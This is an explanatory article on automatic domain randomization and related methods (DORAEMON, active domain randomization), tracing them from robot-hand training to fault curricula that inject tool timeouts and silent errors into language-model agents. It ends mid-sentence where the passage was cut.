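# Automatic domain randomization and the adaptive widening of tool-fault severity in agent training

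## What are domain randomization, tool faults and fault curricula?

Domain randomization is a way of training a machine-learning system in simulation so that it still works outside the simulation. Engineers train the system in many simulated environments with randomly drawn physical or visual properties, so that the real environment falls within the range it has already seen. Robotics researchers took up the method around 2017. Two years later, a team at OpenAI automated part of it with automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens the range of a property when the system performs well at the edge of that range and narrows it when the system performs poorly there. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used ADR to train a robot hand to manipulate the cube.

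By 2026, researchers had applied domain randomization to language models that use software tools. They mostly randomize tool faults, such as a search that times out or a database that returns an outdated record.

### Policies, rollouts and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and scoring the results. The system, called the agent, follows a policy, usually a neural network, which takes in the current situation and gives a probability to each available action. An episode is one attempt at a task, and a rollout is the recorded sequence of situations and actions from that attempt. During an episode, the environment returns numerical rewards. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck across a table. Each episode had 100 steps and took about four seconds, and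 the reward was 0 at every step where the puck was close enough to its target and −1 at every other step. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the network to raise the average return.

A language-model agent fits the same frame. The model receives a written task and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a structured call, which *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats as a pair of a tool name and a set of arguments. A surrounding program runs the tool and appends the result to the model's text. This repeats until the model gives its answer or reaches a limit. The agent observes only the returned text, not the condition of the services behind the tools.

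For such agents the reward often arrives only at the end. In the common recipe that Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, describe, a verifier checks whether the finished rollout satisfies the task and gives it a single score. The model attempts each task many times (64 in their experiments), and an algorithm such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares the attempts with one another. It gives rollout *i* an advantage of

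$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the rollout's reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards in the group. Training makes the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the agent tries a task four times and succeeds once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the group teaches nothing, and the same goes for four successes. So difficulty matters a good deal: a task is useful while the agent sometimes solves it and sometimes does not.

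### The reality gap and hand-set ranges

Training a physical robot by trial and error is slow and can damage it, so simulators are an attractive alternative. But simulators omit some physical effects, such as bending parts, slack in the gears, and wear, which Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) list in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They call the resulting mismatch between simulation and reality the "reality gap". Peng and colleagues note that policies also tend to exploit quirks of the simulator and learn moves that no real robot could make.

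Tobin and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a model trained on enough variety in simulation may handle the real world as one more variation. They trained a network to locate objects on a table from rendered images labelled with the correct positions, which is supervised learning and involves no policy. They set the limits of the variation by hand. Each scene had between 0 and 10 distractor objects, the camera sat anywhere within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm, and every surface had a random colour, gradient or checker pattern with no attempt at realism. On real photographs the detector was off by about 1.5 cm on average, and a robot that relied on it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials. Removing distractors from the training images raised the error on real scenes with distractors from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm.

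Peng and colleagues applied domain randomization to physics and to reinforcement learning. Their simulator had 95 random parameters, all with hand-set ranges. Each link of the arm weighed between a quarter and four times its default, the puck's friction ran from 0.1 to 5, and the table stood between 73 and 77 cm high. The simulator drew new values for most parameters at the start of each episode and kept them fixed throughout, so a policy with some memory could infer the puck's properties from the first few pushes.

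On the real arm, the policy with memory succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, while a memoryless policy trained without randomization failed all 10 of its trials. Comparing these two slightly overstates the benefit of randomization, because the policies also differ in memory. A memoryless policy trained with randomization succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, which is a fairer comparison, though 12 trials is not many. The team also retrained the policy with memory while holding single parameters fixed. Success on the real arm fell to 29% without random variation in the time between actions, and to 25% without simulated sensor noise.

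Someone still has to choose each of those ranges. Akkaya and colleagues recall that OpenAI's previous robot-hand project took a lot of manual tuning, with constant switching between simulator and robot, and that tuning gets less intuitive with each added parameter. If the ranges are too narrow, real conditions fall outside them, but if they are too wide, the policy may learn poorly or become overcautious, a problem called over-randomization.

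### Curricula and performance gates

A curriculum orders training from easy to hard. The simplest kind follows a fixed schedule, introducing harder environments after a certain number of updates whether or not the agent is ready. A curriculum with a performance gate makes training harder only after some score passes a threshold. ADR is a gated curriculum. For the robot hand, it began with a single environment that matched measurements of the physical robot, and it allowed wider variation as the number of successes per episode passed a set level.

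Chen and colleagues use the robustness gap to decide when to make training harder. The gap is the success rate without faults minus the success rate with faults on the same tasks. When the gap for a given type of disturbance drops below 0.05, they raise both the difficulty of that disturbance and the share of rollouts that contain it, up to half of all rollouts. But the gap can also be small because the agent fails most tasks even without faults. An agent that solves 4% of its tasks with working tools and 2% with broken ones has a gap of 0.02, so it would move on to harder training even if it hasn't learned to cope with faults.

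### Faults in tools

A tool fault is a deliberate disturbance of a tool call or its result. The tester or trainer introduces it through an injector, which is software that sits between the agent and the tool. Dependability engineers use "fault" for the underlying cause and "failure" for what the caller observes. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) follows this usage. (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between agents and tools.) When an injector is used, the disturbance is itself the cause, so the distinction mostly stops mattering. Faults vary in how often they occur, how much they delay the result, and what kind of thing goes wrong.

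The **fault rate** is the probability that the injector disturbs a given tool call. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, defines a light profile in which 5 to 10% of calls fail, a medium one at 15 to 20% and a heavy one at 25 to 30%. Because the rate applies to each call, long tasks meet more faults than short ones, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes about its own injector. At a 20% rate with independent draws, a three-call task has about a 49% chance of meeting at least one fault, and a ten-call task about an 89% chance. Some experiments don't use a rate. In the runtime-error tests of Zhou and colleagues, the injector always disturbs the agent's first tool call and no others. Scores from such tests are not directly comparable with scores at a stated rate.

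**Latency.** Latency is the time a tool takes to respond, and a latency fault increases it. The injector in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) delays a response by about 15 seconds. The one that Iannillo and colleagues built waits 30 seconds or, in a variant they call a silent drop, returns nothing. A language model reads text, and a delay usually doesn't show up in that text. The delay starts to matter when it uses up a time budget or when the client software stops waiting and reports a timeout, at which point the slow tool has in effect failed. Zhou and colleagues cite a default setting in LangChain, a widely used agent framework, that puts no time limit on a request, so one unresponsive tool can stall an agent indefinitely.

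Tool faults can be explicit or silent. An explicit fault returns an error message, such as the "404" of a missing web page. A silent fault returns a normal-looking result that is wrong, stale or partial. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a late inventory update that produces a negative stock count. A negative count is at least suspicious, but if a tool reports twelve items when the shop has nine, the agent has no such hint.

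Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared how agents respond to explicit tool errors and to plausible wrong values. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks while an injector disturbed one tool call per run. Another model, which wasn't told what the injector had done, judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and in 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates how often agents caught the injected fault, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs without one, partly because the tools produce some errors of their own. The judge matched a human coder on about 86% of a checked sample.

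Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault can clear when the agent repeats the call, as when a busy service rejects a request and accepts it a moment later. A persistent fault, such as an account suspended by the provider, lasts for the whole episode, however often the agent retries. The agent should therefore retry after a transient fault, but after a persistent one it should switch to another tool that does the same job or, if there is none, stop cleanly. Zhu and colleagues combine the two distinctions to get four modes of failure. A silent, persistent fault leaves the agent with the least information, since there is no error to read and repeating the call returns another wrong answer.

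The injector's schedule determines how long a fault lasts, regardless of how the error is worded. In AgentRobustBench, an authorization error appears only on the first call, and an agent earns full credit by trying the correct tool again. A real expired credential would normally keep failing until someone renewed it.

It is harder to establish how common each kind is in practice. Iannillo and colleagues classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and built a fault profile from the failures they found. In that profile, 71.2% of failures are explicit errors, 19.1% are silent content errors and 9.7% are timing problems. Permanent failures make up 91.3% of the total. The profile surely overstates persistence, since people seldom file a bug report about a glitch that went away, and the researchers treat it as a stress test. Because it counts reports,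 it is at best a rough guide to the target distribution, the mix of faults an agent will meet in deployment.

### The analogy and its weak point

Zhou and colleagues make the comparison with robotics outright. In their version noisy text takes the place of sensor noise, transient service errors take the place of inaccurate physics, and distractor tools take the place of visual clutter. A version restricted to tool faults looks like this:

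| Robot | Range or setting in Peng and colleagues | Tool-using agent | Example setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.1 to 5 for the puck | Error rate | Gupta: 5 to 30% of calls |
| Sensor noise | Random error, 5% of each reading's usual spread | Corrupted output | Kraishan: numbers off by 20 to 60% |
| Action delay | 1 to 8 milliseconds extra on average | Slow response | Iannillo and colleagues: 30 seconds |

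The comparison with tool faults is imperfect because the robot's parameters are mostly numbers. A friction of 0.6 lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and a policy that copes with both of those will very probably cope with 0.6. A training program can also test the policy at either end of a range of frictions and then move that limit outward by a small step. The vast majority of the parameters that Akkaya and colleagues randomized are single numbers with a lower and an upper bound.

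Some tool-fault settings work the same way. A trainer can raise an error rate from 10% to 15%, or a delay from five seconds to ten. The size of a corruption is harder to use as a measure of severity, because a price that is off by 30% may do more damage than one that is off by a factor of a thousand, which almost any agent would question. Kinds of failure, such as "expired credential" and "stale record", are not points on a numerical range, and there is nothing halfway between them. An agent that has learned to request a new credential is not obviously better prepared to check the date of a record.

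The designer of a fault curriculum therefore has to make a choice that robotics engineers could mostly avoid. The designer can rank the kinds of fault by how hard each makes the task, though no physical scale provides that ranking, or fix the list of kinds in advance and widen only the rates and delays. In both cases, it is unclear whether widening the ranges as the agent improves still works when the disturbances are kinds of failure.

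## How does automatic domain randomization widen its ranges?

ADR keeps two numbers for every randomized property of the simulator, a lower bound and an upper bound, and moves each of them separately. With *d* properties, or parameters, there are 2*d* bounds. In an ordinary training episode the simulator draws each parameter independently, with every value between the bounds equally likely:

$$\lambda_i \sim U(\phi_i^L,\ \phi_i^H), \qquad i = 1, \dots, d$$

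Here $\lambda_i$ is the value of parameter *i* in that episode, and $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are its current bounds.

### One iteration of the algorithm

For policy training, Akkaya and colleagues started with both bounds of each parameter at its measured value, so that each range was a single point. From then on, each iteration had an even chance of being an ordinary rollout or a boundary test. In an ordinary rollout the simulator draws every parameter from its current range, the policy plays an episode, and the data go to the learning algorithm. A boundary test runs as follows:

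1. The algorithm picks one parameter at random and tosses a coin to choose its lower or its upper bound.
2. It sets that parameter exactly to the chosen bound and draws all the others from their current ranges.
3. The policy plays an episode, and the algorithm adds the number of successes to a buffer that belongs to this bound.
4. Once the buffer holds 240 results, the algorithm averages them and empties the buffer.
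5. If the average is 20 or more, the bound moves outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, the bound moves inward by 0.02. Between 10 and 20 it stays put.

A success is one completed subgoal, such as turning a face of the cube, and an episode ends after 50 successes. A policy passes if it averages 20 of a possible 50 successes at the edge of a range.

Testing at the edge matters because an average over the whole range can hide a failure there. If delays run from 0 to 40 milliseconds and the policy fails whenever the delay exceeds 35, uniform draws exceed that limit only one time in eight, and the average over all episodes barely drops. The boundary tests also supply training data, since discarding them would waste half of all the simulated experience. As a result, the policy trains on far more edge conditions than uniform draws alone would provide.

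The step of 0.02 is on an abstract scale, and a separate formula converts each parameter to a physical quantity. For the cube's size, the formula is $x = x_0 e^{0.15\lambda}$, where $x_0$ is the default of 5.7 cm, so one step changes the size by about 0.3%. By the end of training, the size ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. The upper bound must therefore have moved outward by a net of about fifty steps. Each step followed 240 test episodes, so widening this one bound took about 12,000 episodes.

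The same rule works for supervised learning. The team also used ADR to train the network that reads the cube's position from camera images. Here the score was the share of test images on which every output came within a target error, such as 5 mm for position. ADR widened the range when the score was above 70% and narrowed it when the score was below 30%.

ADR automates only the width of each range, which engineers no longer have to guess for each stage of training. They still choose which parameters to randomize, the formula that sets each one's scale, the two thresholds and an absolute cap on the bounds (4.0 on the abstract scale).

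### Action delay through four updates

Action delay is the time between the policy's decision and the motor's response. The OpenAI simulator computes it as the size of $\lambda$ multiplied by two random factors centred on 1, one drawn once per episode and the other at every step. To simplify the arithmetic, this example treats the parameter as the delay itself, with a calibrated value of 10 milliseconds and a step size of 2 milliseconds. The thresholds and buffer size below are real, and the other numbers are invented.

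| Update | Delay in the 240 test episodes | Average successes | Decision | Range afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 10 to 10 ms |
| 1 | 10 ms (upper bound) | 31 | Widen | 10 to 12 ms |
| 2 | 12 ms (upper bound) | 24 | Widen | 10 to 14 ms |
| 3 | 10 ms (lower bound) | 33 | Widen | 8 to 14 ms |
| 4 | 14 ms (upper bound) | 9 | Narrow | 8 to 12 ms |

After the second update, the simulator starts drawing delays of up to 14 ms, although the policy has only passed a test at 12. Each widening extends the range one step past the last delay the policy passed, and the next test at the new bound determines whether the extension stays. Here the policy fails at 14 ms, so training no longer includes delays above 12 ms. The bound stays at 12 if the next average there is 15, and the algorithm tries 14 again if it is 20 or more.

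The delay range can shrink even if the policy has not become worse at handling delays. While the buffer at 14 ms was filling up, the ranges for friction and cube size may have widened too, and every test at 14 ms samples from those wider ranges. An average of 9 could mean that 14 ms is too long, or that it is too long only when the cube is slippery. The algorithm narrows the delay range in either case.

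### The Rubik's cube training run

An existing solver program computed the moves that would solve the puzzle, and the policy had to carry them out with a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a humanoid robot hand with 20 actuated joints. Each subgoal was either to turn the top face by 90 degrees or to flip the whole cube so that another face was on top. The policy received a reward for getting closer to the current subgoal, 5 points for reaching it and −20 for dropping the cube. An episode ended when the policy had reached 50 subgoals, dropped the cube, or taken too long to reach the next subgoal.

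The simulated cube had 26 rigid pieces, and the team calibrated it only roughly because it wanted a plausible starting point for ADR. The policy network contained a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which gives the policy a memory of the episode by carrying a set of numbers from one time step to the next.

Training was unusually large for a robotics project, running on and off for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. The policy accumulated roughly 13 thousand years of simulated experience. Over those months the team improved the simulation, altered the ADR algorithm and changed the network architecture. Restarting would have taken weeks or months, so the team trained each new network to imitate the old one and continued from there. The final policy therefore doesn't come from one fixed procedure that another laboratory could repeat, and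 it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

One controlled experiment isolated the effect of widening gradually, using the simpler task of turning a block to a target orientation. The team froze the bounds that an earlier ADR run had reached at four stages and trained new policies from scratch on each set. It also trained a policy with ADR starting from no randomization, then scored all the policies in simulation on a separate, hand-designed set of environments. The ADR policy reached a high score much sooner than any of the others, and the wider the frozen ranges, the longer training took. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that on a hard enough task, training from scratch on wide ranges would fail because the policy would succeed too rarely to learn from the rewards.

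### Adaptation during an episode

The main hypothesis behind ADR is that a network with limited capacity can't store a suitable way of moving for each training environment if the environments are varied enough, so it does better to infer what the current hand and cube are like during the episode and adjust. The network's weights are fixed after training, so the adjustment has to happen in the LSTM's memory. Akkaya and colleagues call this emergent meta-learning, meaning that the policy learns about the dynamics of the current environment without explicit instruction to do so.

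Instead of adapting, the policy might have settled on one cautious technique that works more or less everywhere. To find out, the team ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand only flipped the cube, up to 50 times, and recorded how long each flip took and how often it failed. After the 10th and 30th flips, they disturbed the trial in one of three ways. If the policy adapts, flips should get faster over a trial, slow down after a disturbance and then speed up again.

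Undisturbed, the policy settled at about 4 seconds per flip, roughly 1.6 seconds faster than its first.

The team wiped the LSTM's memory and left the physics alone. The next flip took significantly longer, and later ones sped up again. Since nothing outside the policy had changed, the slowdown must come from the lost memory. That flip was still faster than those at the start of a trial, and the failure rate stayed close to zero. The team's explanation is that the hand already had the cube in a good position by then, whereas each trial starts from a random one. So some of the 1.6 seconds that the policy gains over a trial comes from a better grip rather than learning.

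**Changed dynamics.** Akkaya and colleagues redrew all the randomized parameters mid-trial but kept the policy's memory. Flips again slowed and recovered, but the policy failed more often than after a memory wipe. The researchers think it kept acting on what it had learned about the old environment. Another possible reason is that a policy that has reached its 10th flip has shown it can handle its current environment, and a fresh draw may put it in a harder one.

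In the third test, the team locked a randomly chosen joint of the hand. The failure rate jumped and then gradually fell. In comparison trials with a joint disabled from the start, the policy kept improving over all 50 flips, but it never did as well as with an intact hand, however long the trial. Policies that lost a joint midway never quite caught up with those that started without it, either because their memory had already adapted to a healthy hand or because they had had fewer flips to learn about the damaged one.

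The average times include only trials that reached 50 flips. Without this restriction, hard environments would drop out of the average early, and even a policy that learned nothing would appear to speed up. The same restriction can't be applied to failure rates because a trial ends when it fails, so part of their decline over a trial may come from hard environments dropping out. The memory wipe gives the clearest evidence of the three tests.

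The team also trained a small separate network to predict, from the LSTM's memory alone, whether a parameter such as the cube's size was above or below its average. At the start of an episode, the predictions were close to guessing. Accuracy for cube size then rose to over 80%, with most of the information arriving within 5 seconds, about the time of the first flip. Accuracy for the cube's mass reached only 50 to 60%, perhaps because mass makes little difference to turning a face. In the block task, policies trained on wider ranges stored more information about size. Training did not reward the policies for storing any of this. On balance, the evidence for adaptation is good, though it all comes from simulation.

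### Results on the real hand

For the physical tests, Akkaya and colleagues gave the hand a solved cube and had it perform a fixed scramble, which is as hard as solving a scrambled cube and easier to set up without mistakes. The full sequence took 43 successful moves, 26 face turns and 17 flips. The best policy completed at least half of the sequence in 60% of trials and all of it in 20%.

The success counts in the ten trials were 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13 and 5, and 22 successes counted as half a scramble. The trial with 42 was one success short of a full scramble, the trial with 21 was one short of half, and two trials reached half exactly. With slightly different luck, the same policy could have scored 70% on half scrambles and 30% on full ones, or 40% and 20%.

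These figures also depended on sensors inside the cube that measured the angles of its faces, while cameras estimated only its position and orientation. When the cameras had to supply the face angles too, the policy got halfway in 20% of trials and never finished. That cube was still modified, with a corner cut out of each centre sticker so that the vision network could tell how far a face had turned. A motion-capture system tracked the fingertips throughout.

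The fairest test of ADR's contribution compares two policies trained for two weeks with the same computing budget, which was smaller than the best policy's. The policy with hand-set ranges averaged 1.8 successes on the real cube and the one with ADR averaged 3.8, and neither got halfway in any trial. The best policy averaged 26.8. Most of the gain from 3.8 to 26.8 came with months of further training on a larger scale. During that time ADR kept supplying harder environments, which the team would otherwise have had to create by widening the ranges by hand.

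The team put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy still managed several turns and flips under each condition. These were demonstrations, with no success counts.

ADR can only widen what the simulator contains. If a real motor does something that no parameter describes, no amount of widening will cover it. The team's answer was to add a second network with random weights, redrawn for every episode, and mix its output into the policy's commands:

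$$a = (1 - \alpha)\, a_{\text{policy}} + \alpha\, a_{\text{random}}$$

ADR then widened the range of $\alpha$ as it did for any other parameter. They also tried training the second network as an opponent that learns to make the policy fail. The random network led to better transfer between simulated environments, which they attributed to it disturbing the policy in more varied ways than the stronger, trained opponent.

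### Changes in later robotics work

In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) ran ADR with much less computation. They trained a four-fingered Allegro Hand, which costs about a tenth as much as OpenAI's hand, to turn a cube to one target orientation after another. Their simulator ran 16,384 environments at once on each of eight graphics processors, and their best policies took two and a half days to train.

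This version kept the boundary test but changed its details. At any time, 40% of the environments tested a bound. Each bound had a queue of its 256 most recent results. The algorithm emptied the queue only when the bound moved, so once the queue was full, each new episode could trigger a move. The upper threshold stayed at 20 successes and the lower one fell to 5, which made contractions rarer. Each parameter had its own step size, which required more tuning, and engineers could set hard limits on any range. Training started from modest hand-set ranges instead of single points.

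The ranges that came out of training include several kinds of delay:

| Parameter | Starting range | Range ADR reached |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the previous action is repeated in place of the new one | 0 to 5% | 0 to 31% |
| Chance that the policy sees an old reading of the cube's pose | 0 to 5% | 0 to 47% |
| Delay of every action, in control steps of 1/30 second | 0 | 0 to 1.5 |
| Friction of the cube, as a multiple of its default | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 1.60 |
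| Stiffness of the hand's joints, as a multiple of its default | 0.3 to 3.0 | 0.3 to 3.52 |

The first two rows are probabilities of a disturbance at each step, so they are the closest robotics analogues of a fault rate. The third row is a delay that must be a whole number of steps, yet ADR moves its bounds by small amounts. Handa and colleagues therefore let the bound take fractional values, added a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to each draw, and rounded the result. When a boundary test sets the delay to 1.2, the action is one step late in 80% of episodes and two steps late in 20%. At 1.3 the split is 70 to 30. Small changes to the bound thus change the difficulty only slightly, because a two-step delay is a longer version of a one-step delay.

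On the real hand, the team ran ten trials on each of three days. The best ADR policy averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 successes in a row, against 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0 for a policy with hand-tuned ranges. The medians were closer, at 14, 20.5 and 12 against 14.5, 9.5 and 9.5, so a few very long runs, including one of 112 successes, account for much of ADR's lead. The ADR policy had also trained for longer, 60 hours against 34. The difference in how the policies failed may be more revealing. With hand-tuned ranges, the cube sometimes got stuck in a position from which the policy could not recover, while the ADR policies worked their way out. But the ADR policies moved a little less smoothly and tended to close their fingers around the cube, which hid it from the cameras.

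Handa and colleagues also point out that ADR doesn't account for how parameters interact, because it moves each bound separately. The final ranges can therefore depend on which parameters widened first, and the policy may improve along one dimension at the expense of another. To reduce this problem, they ran a separate copy of ADR on each of the eight processors, so that training drew on eight different sets of extremes.

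ADR has since become a standard option in robotics software. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a simulation framework for robot learning, includes it as a configurable curriculum with ready-made settings for hand manipulation. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) compares ways for a policy to explore hand movements and uses the DeXtreme task as one of its benchmarks. The ranges in that task still widen whenever the policy meets a success threshold, and the paper plots their average log width over training as a measure of progress, next to the success count.

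Other recent work uses the name for something simpler. *DextrAH-RGB* (2024), on grasping objects with a robot hand guided by cameras, gives each parameter a starting setting and a final one. The multiplier on an object's mass, for example, starts fixed at 1 and varies between 0.5 and 3 by the end. *AnyViewDex* (2026) adapts that training pipeline and divides the progression into 50 levels. *ADEPT* (2026), another project on robot hands, also has 50 levels, and training moves up one whenever the running success rate exceeds 0.4. Several quantities that change with the level in ADEPT aren't random ranges. Gravity rises from zero to its value on Earth, and the tolerance for reaching a goal shrinks from 5 cm to 2 cm.

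A shared ladder of this kind needs only one success rate, where the original algorithm needs a separate buffer for every bound. But someone has to decide by hand how wide each range should end up, which ADR was meant to automate. One badly chosen parameter can also hold back all the others, since their ranges widen together, and the overall success rate won't show which parameter is responsible.

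Some training recipes use even less feedback. In *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy's success rate determines when randomization begins, and all the ranges then grow on a fixed exponential curve. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) uses a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on performance. Gravity reaches full strength by step 130,000, and random pushes start at that point and grow until step 170,000.

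*HORIZON* (2026) instead adds feedback. When an expansion fails, ADR moves the bound back and keeps training the same network, while HORIZON can return to a saved checkpoint and then probe the boundary in finer steps. As a reason for this caution, the paper cites evidence that wider randomization of physical dynamics does not always help four-legged robots walk.

Some recent papers still set randomization by hand. *DexMani* (2026), on rotating objects in a robot hand, applies a listed set of noise and lighting variations. In *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025), joint stiffness varies between 0.3 and 3.0 times its default, and each simulated robot keeps its value throughout training. Handa and colleagues started from the same range, and ADR changed only the upper end, raising it to 3.52.

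## Can the training distribution be learned instead of widened step by step?

ADR moves one bound at a time by a fixed step and always samples uniformly between the bounds. Another option is to optimize the sampling distribution alongside the policy. This requires an objective that defines a good training distribution, and researchers have proposed very different ones. Some have searched for the environments in which the agent behaves most unusually, some for the broadest distribution it can still handle, and some for the distribution that best reproduces what a real robot does.

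### Sampling where the agent behaves differently

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, doubted that all environments within a range are equally useful for training. They first experimented with Lunar Lander, a small simulated game in which the agent has to land a spacecraft gently. They varied only the strength of the main engine, from 8 to 20 with a default of 13, and found that weak engines made landing harder. An agent trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range than one trained on the whole range.

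In Lunar Lander a few tests are enough to find the hard region. With eight interacting parameters it is much harder to find, so the team trained a second set of policies, the samplers, to look for it. The method shares the abbreviation ADR with OpenAI's algorithm but works differently:

1. Each sampler (there were 10 for Lunar Lander and 15 for the other tasks) proposes a parameter setting.
2. The agent plays an episode in each proposed environment and another in a reference environment, which has the simulator's default settings.
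3. A separate network, the discriminator, estimates from each rollout whether it came from a randomized environment or from the reference one.
4. The sampler receives a reward of $r_D = \log D_\psi(y \mid \tau)$, where $D_\psi$ is the discriminator, $\tau$ is the rollout and $y$ labels the type of environment. The reward is high when the discriminator easily recognizes the rollout as randomized.
5. The agent trains on the randomized rollouts only, and the samplers and the discriminator train too.

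An extra term in the samplers' update pushes them apart so they don't all propose the same setting. As the agent gets better at a setting, its rollouts there look more like the reference ones, so the samplers' reward falls and they move to other settings. In Lunar Lander, they sampled almost uniformly for the first 650,000 of a million steps, then concentrated on strong engines until about step 800,000, and finally on weak ones.

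The team also tested agents on conditions harder than any in training. In one task, a simulated arm had to push a puck whose friction and damping ranged from 0.67 to 1.0 times their defaults in training and from 0.5 to 0.67 times in testing. At the low values, the puck keeps sliding after a push. Active domain randomization beat uniform sampling in all but one test region, and agents trained with uniform sampling lost some of what they had learned early on. On real robot arms with changed motor torques or puck friction, the method did as well as uniform sampling or better, and its results varied less. Each real-robot result is based on 125 trials, but only five trained policies per method.

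The discriminator can't distinguish a hard environment from an impossible one. When Mehta and colleagues first ran Lunar Lander, they let engine strength fall to 6, though below about 8 the lander almost always hits the ground too fast. The samplers concentrated on those weak engines, and the agent learned degenerate behavior. Raising the lower limit to 8 fixed the problem. Lopsided sampling does show which part of a range is causing trouble before anyone tries the policy on a robot, which the team counts as a benefit, but someone still has to notice it and correct the range by hand.

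### The broadest distribution the agent can cope with

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, put a success requirement into the objective. Their method, DORAEMON, makes the distribution as broad as possible while the agent still succeeds often enough. Entropy is their measure of breadth. For a uniform distribution over one range, entropy is the logarithm of the range's width, so widening the range raises it. After each batch of training episodes, DORAEMON solves

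$$\max_{q}\ \mathcal{H}(q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(q) \ge \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad D_{KL}(q \,\|\, q_{\text{old}}) \le \epsilon$$

Here $q$ is the new distribution from which the simulator draws its parameters, and $q_{\text{old}}$ is the current one. $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy. $S(q)$ is the probability that the current policy succeeds in an environment drawn from $q$, and $\alpha$ is the lowest acceptable success probability, 0.5 in the main experiments. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution is from the old one, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of each update.

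The new distribution hasn't produced any episodes yet, so DORAEMON estimates its success rate by reweighting the episodes the agent has just played:

$$\hat{S}(q) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n z_n, \qquad w_n = \frac{q(x_n)}{q_{\text{old}}(x_n)}$$

$x_n$ is the parameter setting of episode *n*, $w_n$ is the episode's weight, and $z_n$ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if not. A success at a setting that the new distribution would draw twice as often as the current one counts double. Every episode therefore helps update every parameter, whereas each of ADR's boundary tests helps update only one bound. If the estimate is too high and the agent's real success rate drops below $\alpha$, a backup step searches for the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate, even if it is narrower.

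DORAEMON requires a success rate of at least $\alpha$ only on average over the whole distribution. An average can hide failures at the edge, as with the 40-millisecond delays discussed earlier. In a toy example, a motorized cart has to balance on a slope of unknown angle, and its motor is too weak to hold it past a certain angle. The policy learned to balance on all feasible slopes, so with $\alpha$ at 0.5, about half the slopes in the final distribution must have been impossible. Tiboni and colleagues accept this because a stricter $\alpha$ of 0.9 kept the distribution narrower and produced policies that coped with fewer environments.

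The DORAEMON experiments covered six simulated control tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop, with ten training runs per method. Each parameter had its own Beta distribution, which started as a narrow peak in the middle of a preset range and could flatten until uniform. In every task, DORAEMON worked across more of the full range than ADR, and ADR's results varied more between runs. Performance on two tasks got worse late in training, probably because some environments had become impossible by then, so the researchers kept the best policy from each run.

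In the real-robot test, a seven-jointed arm had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. The box's weight was off-centre by an unknown amount. The team randomized 17 parameters in training, produced ten policies with each method, and tested each policy in three real set-ups.

| Training method | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Average distance from target on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
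| No randomization | 15% | 4 of 30 | 8.1 cm |
| Full ranges from the start | 0.02% | 0 of 30 | 23.3 cm |
| LSDR | 38% | 14 of 30 | 7.4 cm |
| ADR | 30% | 8 of 30 | 4.2 cm |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 18 of 30 | 2.7 cm |

LSDR is an earlier method that moves a bell-shaped distribution towards a wide target fixed in advance. On the robot it had only four fewer successes than DORAEMON, a difference that could easily be luck. The gap between DORAEMON and ADR is more convincing because DORAEMON also did better in simulation. But all methods had the same limited training, and Tiboni and colleagues attribute ADR's poor results to how slowly it widens its ranges. OpenAI's months-long run gave ADR far more time to widen them. In simulation, DORAEMON's best policy came from an intermediate distribution, and results declined as the distribution approached uniform.

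Researchers have since applied DORAEMON in other fields. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares it with hand-set uniform ranges for training a controller on a simulated laser. DORAEMON's distribution for one of the laser's parameters barely changed after the fourth of 20 updates.

Neither ADR nor DORAEMON, as tested, can represent dependencies between parameters, such as a heavy box being manageable only on a smooth table. Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, therefore used a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns a simple distribution into one of almost any shape. Their method, GoFlow, maximizes a sum:

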